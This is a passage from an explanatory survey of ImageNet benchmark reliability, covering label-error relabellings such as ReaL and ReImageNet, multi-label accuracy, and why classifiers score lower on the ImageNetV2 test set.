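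Tsipras and colleagues relabelled 10,000 images, ten per class. For each image, they collected the top five predictions of ten classifiers, asked annotators yes-or-no questions to discard unlikely classes, and showed the remaining classes together to a new group of annotators. This second group chose one label for each object and marked the main object. They found objects from more than one class in 2,156 images, and in 650 of those, most annotators picked a main object other than the one in the original label. Across all images, the annotators' main label matched the original about 80% of the time. The other 20% is not an error rate for the original labels, because the annotators were untrained and had to choose between classes such as breeds of terrier.

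Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to choose which labels people should check. The algorithm uses a trained ResNet-50's class probabilities to estimate how often images of one class carry the label of another, and therefore how many labels are wrong. It then flags that many images, starting with those where the probability of the original label is furthest below that of the most probable other class. Crowd workers checked the 5,440 flagged images and confirmed 2,916 label errors, or 5.83% of the validation set.

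This count includes 597 images in which most workers saw both the original class and the suggested one. The original labels of these images would count as correct in most other studies, and excluding them lowers the rate to 4.6%. The workers reached no majority on another 598 images. Of the rest, most workers preferred the suggested class for 1,428 images and saw neither class in 293.

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images and published the result, ReImageNet, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators, who worked through groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, the annotators studied its images, wrote a definition of each class and discussed unclear cases with the researchers. They then drew a box around each object that stood out and gave it one or more labels. For each image, the software displayed boxes proposed by an object detector and 20 classes suggested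 by OpenCLIP. In a second round, annotators are now checking their work against suggestions from language models that take both images and text as input.

| Relabelling | Images that people checked | Original label rejected | More than one accepted class | No accepted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 24,889 | 15.7% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | no overall estimate | 21.6% | not reported |
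| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 5.8% | not measured for the whole set | not measured for the whole set |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 12% | 33.3% | 3.8% |

ReImageNet's 12% consists of 4,150 images that show objects from the 1,000 classes but none from the labelled class, and 1,886 images that show nothing from any of the classes.

### Why the estimates differ

Researchers know roughly how many ImageNet labels are wrong, but are much less sure which ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared ReaL and ReImageNet image by image and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. Guo puts the share of wrong labels at 15.7% under ReaL and 11.1% under ReImageNet, leaving out the 2% of images on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. Because most labels are right, two unrelated sets of judgements with those rates would still agree on about 77% of images.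 The figures also imply that the original label is wrong under both relabellings for only about 6% of images, and under at least one for about 20%.

Earlier relabellings also disagreed with one another. Kisel and colleagues compared them in 2024 and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study. Only 33% of all validation images had received identical labels from every study that reviewed them.

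One cause is the choice of images to check. Northcutt and colleagues could not find a wrong label if ResNet-50 also favoured it, so their count is a lower bound on errors of the kind they looked for. ReaL could also miss errors, because it kept the original label wherever six classifiers agreed with it. It still has the highest error rate in the table, and a likely reason is its strict rule for accepting a class. Raters were told to answer yes only if they were 95% sure, and ReaL accepted no class for 6.3% of images, compared with 3.8% in ReImageNet.

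The number of labels counted as wrong also depends on how each class is defined. ReImageNet's annotators based their definitions on the validation photographs and renamed a class if its name did not fit. For example, WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but most photographs in the class show corn on the cob and similar forms of maize. Many of these labels are correct under a definition based on the photographs but could be wrong under a strict reading of WordNet. Annotators also differ in expertise, which affects animal labels most. The ReImageNet team looked up species on iNaturalist, a site with expert-verified photographs, but none of the annotators was a wildlife specialist.

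The share of images with several classes varies most, from 14.9% in ReaL to 33.3% in ReImageNet. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to their initial instructions, which asked for every visible object, even a sock a few dozen pixels wide. They later limited the task to objects that a viewer notices at once. A single object can also have several labels. The software automatically adds "mushroom" to every "agaric", a kind of mushroom, and annotators label a round wall clock both "wall clock" and "analog clock".

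### Scores on the corrected labels

Multi-label accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it is any of the classes that annotators found in the image. Let $L_i$ be the set of those classes for image $i$, and let $L_i^*$ be the same set with equivalent classes added, such as "notebook" wherever "laptop" appears. If $c_{i1}$ is the classifier's top prediction and $V$ is the set of images with at least one valid class, then

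$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} \mathbf{1}\big[c_{i1} \in L_i^*\big].$$

For a photograph of an ox beside a barn and a fence, "ox", "barn" and "fence" all count as correct. In ReImageNet, $V$ contains 48,114 images. The table shows the scores reported by Volkov and colleagues for nine classifiers on these images, with the original and the new labels.

| Classifier | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet labels | Change (points) |
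|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | convolutional | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | convolutional | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | matches images with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| SigLIP 2 (smaller) | matches images with text | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 |
| SigLIP | matches images with text | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 |
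| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |

Label correction raises scores more for models that depend less on ImageNet's own training labels. EfficientNetV2-XL gains less than the two SigLIP 2 models and falls behind both. The multimodal models still score far below the convolutional networks, but their task is different. They describe the image in free text, and software then picks the class name closest in meaning, which introduces further errors.

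Accepting several answers per image hardly favours crowded photographs. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on images with one valid class, 90.7% on those with two and 92.3% on those with six or more. Volkov and colleagues suggest that crowded scenes are also harder to classify, which offsets the extra chances of giving a correct answer.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found the same pattern in a partial relabelling of 625 classes. EVA-02 lost 0.1 points, GPT-4o gained 6.0 and PaliGemma 2 gained 10.8. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the scoring counted every prediction as correct on the 1,345 images with no valid class. The later study of all 1,000 classes leaves such images out.

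Beyer and colleagues found that as models improved over time, gains on the original labels came with smaller gains on ReaL. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of their models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on the original labels and 82.9% on ReaL, while EfficientNet-L2 scored 88.4% and 90.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 12.3 points to 7.6. Both networks scored higher on ReaL partly because it omits 3,163 difficult images. Volkov and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing both sets of labels on the same images.

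Beyer and colleagues also scored the original labels as if they were a classifier's predictions. The original labels scored 90.02% on ReaL, while two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-L2 and BiT-L, each scored about 90.5%. By this measure, the networks' predictions described the images slightly better than the labels used to evaluate them.

Correcting labels affects rankings less than scores. Northcutt and colleagues found that removing or correcting the wrong labels they had identified left the relative order of models unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and the corrected labels less often. To test when this would change the ranking, the team raised the proportion of mislabelled images in the test. An increase of 6% was enough for the small ResNet-18 to overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels. The ImageNet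 ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but a company whose own images have more labelling errors could choose the wrong network.

### A ceiling near 91.4%

Suppose that a classifier named only objects that ReImageNet's annotators found. The annotators rejected the original label on 2,763 images with one valid class and on 1,387 with several. The classifier would therefore disagree with the original label on all 4,150 of these images. Its highest possible score on the original labels would be

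$$\frac{48{,}114 - 2{,}763 - 1{,}387}{48{,}114} \approx 91.4\%.$$

EVA-02 scores 91.33%, about 20 images below this ceiling, but it gets there partly by predicting labels that annotators reject. Its score amounts to about 43,940 matches with the original labels. Where annotators accept the original label, EVA-02 names a valid class on 96.91% of single-class images and 96.68% of the others, or about 42,570 images in total. Even if it picked the original label on all of these, about 1,370 matches must come from the 4,150 images where annotators reject the original label. EVA-02 therefore predicts the rejected label on at least about a third of those images. The same calculation for EfficientNet-L2 gives at least 1,100 images.

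On the full validation set, the 1,886 images with no valid class lower the ceiling to 87.9%, but EVA-02 scores 90.73%. The difference between its two scores implies that it predicts the original label on about 1,420 of those 1,886 images, or three-quarters of them.

Some of these matches have an innocent explanation. If a photograph shows a species that is not on the list, a search engine and a classifier are both likely to return the most similar class. In other cases the annotators may be wrong and the original label right, especially for animals. But animals cannot explain the whole pattern, because the partial relabelling by Kisel and colleagues left out most fine-grained wildlife and EVA-02 gained no accuracy there either.

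Photographs with several valid classes give more direct evidence that networks learn patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often an "unbiased oracle", which knows every valid class and picks one at random, would match the original label. For photographs labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, the oracle would match 29.9% of the time. EfficientNet-L2 matched 71.1% of the time, and VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, 60.0%. Tsipras and colleagues describe photographs of soldiers in a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Annotators consider the military uniform the main object, but networks predict "pickelhaube", the original label. A network can learn to do this from the training set, where pictures labelled "pickelhaube" often contain uniforms but pictures labelled "military uniform" rarely contain the helmet.

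ReImageNet's label counts allow a rough version of the oracle calculation for the whole set. If the rejected labels are spread evenly over images with two, three or more classes, a classifier that recognized every object and picked one valid class at random would score about 72% on the original labels. Scores near 90% therefore require skill at guessing which object the label refers to. Some of this guessing is reasonable, since people also tend to name the most prominent object. But in nearly a third of the multi-object images that Tsipras and colleagues studied, the label did not match the object people considered the main one.

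A network can therefore exceed the accuracy ceiling by predicting more of the labels that annotators reject, which would raise its reported accuracy without making it better at recognising objects. Among classifiers that already score about 90%, higher top-1 accuracy on the original labels is weak evidence of better recognition.

Flawed labels also affect training. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels were inconsistent with BiT-L's predictions. A ResNet-50 trained for 900 passes over the remaining images scored 77.4% on the original validation labels, up from 75.9%, and 83.3% on ReaL, up from 81.6%. With only 90 passes, the gains were 0.4 and 0.3 points. A network can memorise more wrong labels when it trains for longer, so removing them helps more.

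### Scores when each image shows one object

Volkov and colleagues also used their boxes to build tests with a single right answer per image. They first cropped tightly to each box, which gave 96,051 crops that covered a third of the photograph on average. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0% on these crops. EfficientNet-L2 fell from 90.5% to 59.1%, and the larger SigLIP 2 fell less, from 89.0% to 71.4%. One of several causes is that many crops are small objects enlarged to fill the frame, which are rare among the whole photographs used for training.

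In a second version, the researchers kept more of the scene by expanding each box as far as possible without touching another. They left out boxes that already overlapped. The resulting 38,628 crops cover 82% of the photograph on average, and each contains exactly one annotated object. EVA-02 scored 77.8%, EfficientNet-L2 77.3% and EfficientNetV2-XL 76.7%. EVA-02's lead over EfficientNetV2-XL shrank from 3.1 points to 1.1, and SigLIP 2 overtook all three with 78.9%.

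The convolutional networks score about 12 points lower on the crops, so lenient scoring is not the only reason for their high accuracy on whole photographs. When a photograph contains several objects, a classifier can predict whichever is easiest to recognise, while the crops also test it on the others. The crops also remove surrounding clues, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

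### Do suggestions from models bias the new labels?

All four relabellings used classifiers to suggest classes or to flag images, because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind. Annotators may accept a plausible suggestion too readily, which would raise the scores of the models that made it and of similar models. Volkov and colleagues hid which model had made each suggestion, but acknowledge that the suggestions may still have influenced their annotators.

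Rescoring one set of EVA-02 predictions with different labels shows how much the relabelling procedure can affect measured accuracy. In 2020, Shankar and colleagues relabelled 20,000 validation images by having experts review the predictions of about 70 classifiers and accept every one they found valid. EVA-02 scores 96.3% with those labels, but 91.2% on the same images with ReImageNet's labels. On the 10,000 images from Tsipras and colleagues, it scores 84.7% with their labels and 91.0% with ReImageNet's. With the original ImageNet labels, it scores close to 91% on both sets of images.

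These figures only partly support the objection. Both earlier teams showed people models' suggestions, yet one team's labels raised EVA-02's score by more than five points and the other's lowered it by six. The teams asked different questions, and reviewers who judge whether a prediction is defensible will accept more answers than annotators who must choose one label per object. The question and the annotators' expertise therefore appear to matter more than whether people saw suggestions.

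For ReImageNet, the objection applies most strongly to the gains of five to six points for multimodal models, because such models supply the suggestions in the second round. In a test by Kisel and colleagues in 2026, annotators reconsidered difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. They adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases and rejected it in the rest, so they did not simply defer to it. But reviewing only disagreements can raise GPT-4o's score but not lower it, because errors that it shares with the annotators are never reviewed. The gains are probably at least partly real, since they had already appeared in the partial relabelling, when OpenCLIP still suggested the classes. Labelling a random sample of images without any suggestions would show how much of the gains is real.

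This objection applies less to the small gains of networks trained on ImageNet's labels, because if suggestions made annotators too generous to classifiers in general, the true gains would be even smaller than one point.

ReaL can also put newer models at a disadvantage. It accepts a class only if one of its six classifiers or the original label proposed it, so a later model gets no credit for correctly naming an object they all missed.

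### Are the remaining mistakes real?

Vasudevan and colleagues examined every apparent mistake of ViT-3B, a transformer with three billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. It scored 96.3% on the labels from Shankar and colleagues, making 676 mistakes. For 221 of these, it predicted a class that no earlier model had suggested for the image. In 140 of those 221 cases, a panel of five researchers decided that the prediction was correct or the existing label was wrong. The panel accepted "taxi" for one unmarked yellow car after recognising a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis in that city look like.

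After reviewing all 676 cases, the panel concluded that 298 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the prediction was correct, the image was unclear or the label was at fault. That left 378 mistakes and raised ViT-3B's accuracy to 97.9%. The panel considered 155 of these mistakes (about 0.8% of the images) major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understands the classes. In one, the network classified a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Most of the 378 were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog.

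This review could raise ViT-3B's accuracy but could hardly lower it. The panel looked only at predictions that the existing labels counted as wrong, so predictions that matched a wrong label still counted as correct. The panel also saw the model's predictions while judging them, which may have made it more likely to accept them. The 97.9% is therefore likely to be too high, but the 155 major mistakes are good evidence that real errors remain. To track such errors, the panel selected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. A later version of the Google model CoCa got 42 of the 68 right, while most networks from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25.

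Guo tested 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers, and found 1,892 validation images that all of them got wrong. Of the 1,833 with a definite verdict in ReImageNet, 61% have a wrong original label, 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Label errors explain a smaller share of an ordinary network's mistakes. A ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, and only 28% of those have a wrong label.

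Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of review and applied it to 962 models. Their program first removes errors that come from overlapping classes or missing labels, which together account for most of some models' top-1 errors. It then checks whether the predicted and correct classes belong to the same one of 161 hand-defined groups of similar classes. Next it looks for objects that resemble the predicted class but are not on ImageNet's list, for unusual examples of a class, and for objects that often appear together, as when a network predicts "ski" for a person in a ski mask. The program counts the remaining errors as severe failures.

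Severe failures fell faster than top-1 error as models improved. For man-made objects, the share of errors that were severe began to drop about three times as fast once top-1 accuracy passed roughly 80%. Convolutional ConvNeXt networks and transformers with the same multi-label accuracy had broadly similar shares of severe errors. Peychev and colleagues conclude that top-1 accuracy understates how good the models are but is still a useful guide to how often they fail severely.

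The program assigns each error the mildest explanation that fits, which tends to make errors look less serious. Of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, it left unexplained 62 that the human panel had categorised, and its category matched the panel's for 73% of the others. That is accurate enough to follow a trend across hundreds of models, but not to determine whether a particular mistake is serious.

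## Why do classifiers score lower on a newly collected ImageNet test set?

Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating the procedure used to collect ImageNet's validation set. It contains 10,000 new photographs, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Convolutional networks score about 12 percentage points lower on these than on the original 50,000. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that years of tuning on one test set were an unlikely cause of the drop. A later study attributed about 70% of the drop to noise in how they had matched the new images to the old ones.

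### How the team repeated the collection

The team searched Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation images, using the WordNet synonyms for each class. They looked for photographs from the year after July 2012, when the contest organisers released the final version of the data. They avoided photographs from the original period, though these were closer in date, because the best of them might already be in ImageNet. The team sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a classifier trained on ImageNet, and would then favour images that such classifiers recognise. For classes with too few good pictures, they widened the search, sometimes to a second year. They collected 208,145 candidates.

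As in the original collection, Mechanical Turk workers selected the images that contained an object of a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The original vote thresholds were never published, and nobody could rehire the workers of 2010 to 2012. Recht and colleagues therefore included at least six images from the original validation set in every task, so that the same workers provided selection frequencies for both old and new images.

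For each class, the researchers sorted the measured validation images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the validation images of goldfish had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that bin. They also removed near-duplicates of ImageNet photographs and inspected every image by eye, replacing unsuitable ones over 33 rounds. At one point, about half of the "great white shark" images showed models or statues, which are less common in the validation set. This review raised a ResNet's accuracy by about four points, so it did not cause the drop.

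### Three test sets from one pool

The set made this way is called MatchedFrequency, and most researchers call it simply ImageNetV2. The team also drew two easier sets from the same candidates. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the original validation set, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Version | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Top-1 change (points) | Top-5 change (points) |
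|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | same mix of frequencies as the validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | the ten highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The team had checked the labels in all three test sets, yet average top-1 accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. That is about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and networks designed to match it. On MatchedFrequency, the best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The best contest entries had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop was equivalent to losing about five years of progress.

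Networks score lower on MatchedFrequency than on the validation set, even though MatchedFrequency has a slightly higher average selection frequency (0.73 against 0.71). It should be slightly easier if selection frequency measured difficulty well. Interpolating between the other two versions suggests that new images would need an average frequency of about 0.90 to be as easy for the networks as the old ones.

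### Three possible sources of the drop

Let $S$ be the original validation set and $\mathcal{D}$ the full range of photographs that the original procedure could have produced, and let $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ be the same for the new collection. If $A$ is a network's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}} - A_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling gap}}.$$

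The adaptivity gap is the amount by which adaptive overfitting raises the score on the original test set. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the two test sets. The sampling gap comes from chance in which 10,000 images the team drew. No developer had tuned a network on the new images, so standard confidence intervals apply to the sampling gap. It is at most about one point at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%, too small to explain a drop of 12 points.

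Nobody can measure the other two gaps directly for a single network, because $A_{\mathcal{D}}$ is unknown. Recht and colleagues separated them by comparing many networks of different ages and accuracies.

### What the slope shows about overfitting

The team tested 64 convolutional networks and three older classifiers with hand-designed features. The abstract gives drops of 11 to 14 points, and the full results for the convolutional networks range from 10.3 to 13.6. The ranking hardly changed, and no convolutional network moved more than five places. A straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one, both in percent:

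$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2.$$

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the validation set. The line predicts an accuracy of 66.7% on the new test set, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19.

Each percentage point that networks gained on the original validation set came with about 1.11 points on ImageNetV2. This slope would be below 1 if much of the progress on ImageNet came from adaptive overfitting, because a gain made purely by choosing settings that happen to suit the validation images does not carry over to new photographs. Newer networks should be affected more, since they have been through more rounds of selection on the same images.

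Recht and colleagues also take the slope to mean that more accurate networks are more robust. A second analysis in the same paper gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a network with skill $s$ classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The network's accuracy on the whole set is then

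$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts accuracies to the probit scale. On this scale, a test set that is harder by a fixed amount but equally varied in difficulty lowers every network's score by the same amount. In percentage points, the same change lowers the accuracy of a network at 57% more than that of a network at 83%, which produces a slope above 1 even if the better network has no extra robustness. The last column of the table shows the published accuracies of five networks on the probit scale.

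| Network | Validation set | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) | Drop (probit scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | 0.37 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 59.7% | 12.7 | 0.35 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On the probit scale, the drop is no smaller for the more accurate networks. It also does not increase steadily from VGG-19 to PNASNet-5-Large, as it would if overfitting had grown with each generation. The evidence against growing overfitting is therefore stronger than the evidence for growing robustness.

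The slope cannot rule out that tuning inflated every network's score by a similar amount. To test for this, the team trained ResNet-50 five more times, each time holding out a different 50,000 training images and adding the validation images to the training data. If ResNet-50's design had been fitted to quirks of the validation images, it should have done worse on other held-out images. Its top-5 accuracy on them was 92.5% to 92.6%, the same as on the validation set, while its accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 84.7%. This is good evidence that tuning did not inflate ResNet-50's score, but the team did not repeat the test with newer networks, whose developers had more time to overfit to the validation set.

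The same replication with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes, gave drops of 3 to 15 points and a slope of 1.69. One network tested there had undergone adversarial training, which made it resistant to small pixel changes. It fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary networks, so this resistance gave it no advantage on new photographs.

### How noisy matching lets in harder images

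These results pointed to the distribution gap, but did not explain why images with matching selection frequencies differed so much in difficulty. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed the difference to the way the images were matched. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of this share, and matching images on rough estimates introduces a bias even if the estimates are right on average.

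Their analogy uses two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. To find coins in pile B that behave like those in pile A, someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the ones from pile B that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will do so. The chosen coins have the same recorded flips as the rigged ones, but they are still fair. Ten more flips would show this for most of them, while rechecking the original ten never would.

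Like pile B, the Flickr candidates include many poor pictures of their class, whereas the validation images had already passed ImageNet's filter. A candidate's high selection frequency is therefore more likely to be partly luck. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose true frequencies follow Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5, among the candidates and Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6, in the validation set. If eight of ten workers select an image, the best estimate of its true frequency is $(2+8)/(4+10) \approx 0.71$ for a candidate and $(3+8)/(5+10) \approx 0.73$ for a validation image. At the same measured frequency of 0.8, candidates therefore have a lower true frequency on average than validation images.

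To see the effect on the whole set, let the candidates follow Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), with density $p_{\text{flickr}}$, and the validation images Beta($\alpha+1$, $\beta$), with density $p_1$. The matching procedure accepts a candidate that $k$ of $n$ workers selected with a probability proportional to the ratio of the two sets' shares of images with that count. For these distributions, the ratio is proportional to $\alpha + k$. An image with true frequency $s$ receives $ns$ votes on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to $\alpha + ns$. The term $ns$ favours clear images by exactly the right amount. The term $\alpha$ is the same for every image, however unclear, and lets in a sample of the unfiltered pool. The new set is therefore a mixture:

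$$p_2(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{flickr}}(s).$$

With ten workers and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so about 71% of the new set follows the intended distribution and 29% follows the raw pool. With 40 workers, the raw pool's share falls to 9%, and it approaches zero only as the number of workers goes to infinity. These distributions were chosen to make the algebra simple, so the percentages for the real ImageNetV2 are different.

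### Measuring selection frequency again

Engstrom and colleagues measured selection frequencies again by showing all of ImageNetV2 and part of the validation set to new workers. Each grid mixed the two kinds of image, and 40 workers saw each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the validation images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the original measurement, the ImageNetV2 average had been two points higher than the validation average.

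Both averages are well above the original 71% and 73%, so the two groups of workers behaved differently. Engstrom and colleagues had paid more and accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks. These changes probably did not favour either set, because the workers did not know where an image came from. The researchers also found the bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected under the noise explanation. When they matched images using five workers' answers, the selection frequency was two to three points higher in those answers than in the remaining ones.

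They then estimated how accurate each network would be on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the validation set. Let $a(s)$ be the network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with true frequency $s$. The adjusted accuracy is

$$A_{\text{adj}} = \int_0^1 a(s)\,p_1(s)\,ds,$$

which gives more weight to clear images because they are more common in the validation set. True frequencies are unobservable even with 40 workers, so the team tried three estimates.

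| Estimate | Average drop that remains (points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 |
| Frequencies as measured by 40 workers | 5.7 |
| The same, corrected with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fitted model of true frequencies | 3.6 |

The jackknife leaves out one worker at a time and uses the resulting changes to estimate the bias that remains with a finite number of workers. The fitted model describes the true frequencies as a blend of three beta distributions and each worker's answer as a biased coin flip. Under this model, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 points of the drop, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points (95% interval). The exact split depends on modelling choices, but the first adjustment removes half of the drop without a model of the true frequencies. The team's analysis indicates that this adjustment is too small, because 40 answers still give a noisy estimate.

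Some of the remaining 3.6 points may also come from the collection process. Some workers tick more boxes than others whatever the image shows, which adds noise that the model leaves out. Both the original workers and the later workers filtered the validation images, but only the later workers filtered the new ones. If the two groups understood a class differently, the validation images would be clearer examples by both standards. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure this effect or separate it from overfitting or from other differences between the photographs.

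The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09. Gains on the validation set still carry over almost fully to new images, so there is no sign of strong adaptive overfitting. But the interval now includes slopes slightly below 1, so the slope no longer supports the claim that newer networks lose less accuracy on the new images.

### Do more of the new images show several objects?

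In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that scores are lower because a larger share of ImageNetV2 photographs contain several of the 1,000 classes, so top-1 accuracy more often counts a valid answer as an error. They tested 315 convolutional networks and transformers. Using the ReaL labels for the validation set and a separate relabelling of ImageNetV2, they found more than one valid class in about 16% of the validation images and 48% of the new ones.

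In one study of 315 networks, top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original images. When any valid class counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point. The study also measured average subgroup multi-label accuracy, which takes as many of a network's top predictions as the image has valid classes and scores them as a group. This accuracy dropped by 0 to 6 points. The study concludes that networks do at least as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original images.

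The evidence in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does not support so strong a conclusion, mainly because the two sets of labels came from different procedures. Annotators of the new images saw 20 suggested classes per image, while ReaL used at most eight, and only for the half of the images that people checked. More suggestions lead annotators to accept more classes, and each accepted class gives a network another answer that counts as correct. The drop would therefore shrink under these labels even if the two sets of photographs were equally crowded. ReImageNet found several classes in about twice as many validation images as ReaL did.

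Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a fairer comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by using one procedure for both sets. In samples of 1,000 images from each, they found several valid classes in 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones, a difference of 4.4 points (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 8.5). If a network were 20 points less accurate on images with several valid classes, this difference would lower its accuracy on the new set by only 0.9 points. The 32-point difference from the mismatched labels would lower it by 6.4 points.

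Top-5 accuracy provides another check. Tsipras and colleagues point out that it avoids most errors caused by several objects in one picture, so if those errors caused most of the drop, the drop should nearly vanish under top-5. But ResNet-50's top-5 error roughly doubled, from 7.5% on the validation set to 15.3% on ImageNetV2.

The drop of 0 to 6 points is hard to interpret. The published formula for the new measure compares the network with the annotators on whether each of the 1,000 classes is present in an image. A network that predicted two wrong classes for an image with two valid ones would still agree with the annotators on 996 classes and score 99.6%. The best score that Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues report on a related test is 74.5%, so they must have computed something else. The measure also groups images by their number of classes and weights the groups equally, so the few hundred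 validation images with five or more classes count as much in total as the 39,394 with one.

Their own results also show a drop that the number of valid classes per image does not explain. When they grouped old and new images by that number, the typical network still scored lower on the new images in most groups, by their measure.

### Can the explanations be added together?

Adding the two effects would count some images twice, because both are part of the distribution gap and can affect the same photograph. If a small mouse sits beside a keyboard and a monitor, some workers may overlook it, which lowers the image's selection frequency, and a network may label the image "monitor". When Engstrom and colleagues gave such images less weight, they also removed part of any multi-label effect. The overlap may be small, though, because workers were told to select an image regardless of clutter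 or other objects. Nobody has measured it. Doing so would require labeling both sets with the same procedure and comparing old and new images that match in both selection frequency and number of valid classes.

The two corrections also change different things, so the amounts by which they reduce the accuracy gap are not comparable. Adjusting for selection frequency changes the mix of images but still scores each prediction against one label. Multi-label scoring keeps the images but changes which answers count as correct on both the old and new test sets.

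### Do classifiers generalize poorly?

Networks probably lose between two and five points of accuracy on new photographs of comparable quality, rather than the 11 to 14 points that the original experiment seemed to show. Engstrom and colleagues found that the new photographs in that experiment were not of the same quality as the old ones. The loss could be smaller still if the double filtering of the validation images matters. The multi-label account may explain part of the remaining loss, but the one-procedure comparison suggests that this part is modest.

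None of the corrections removes networks' sensitivity to the choice of images. Even with correct labels and photographs from a single website, changing the rule for choosing images shifted average accuracy by 14 points. A top-1 accuracy of 80% therefore applies only to images as clear as those in the validation set, and a company whose photographs are less clear should expect lower accuracy. The ranking of networks is much more stable than their accuracies.

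The ImageNetV2 images are harder for networks, but not measurably harder for people who have learned the classes. Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people on both the original test set and ImageNetV2, accepting any valid class as correct. The people were equally accurate on the two sets, while every network scored lower on ImageNetV2.

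## How much does repeated use of one test set inflate accuracy?
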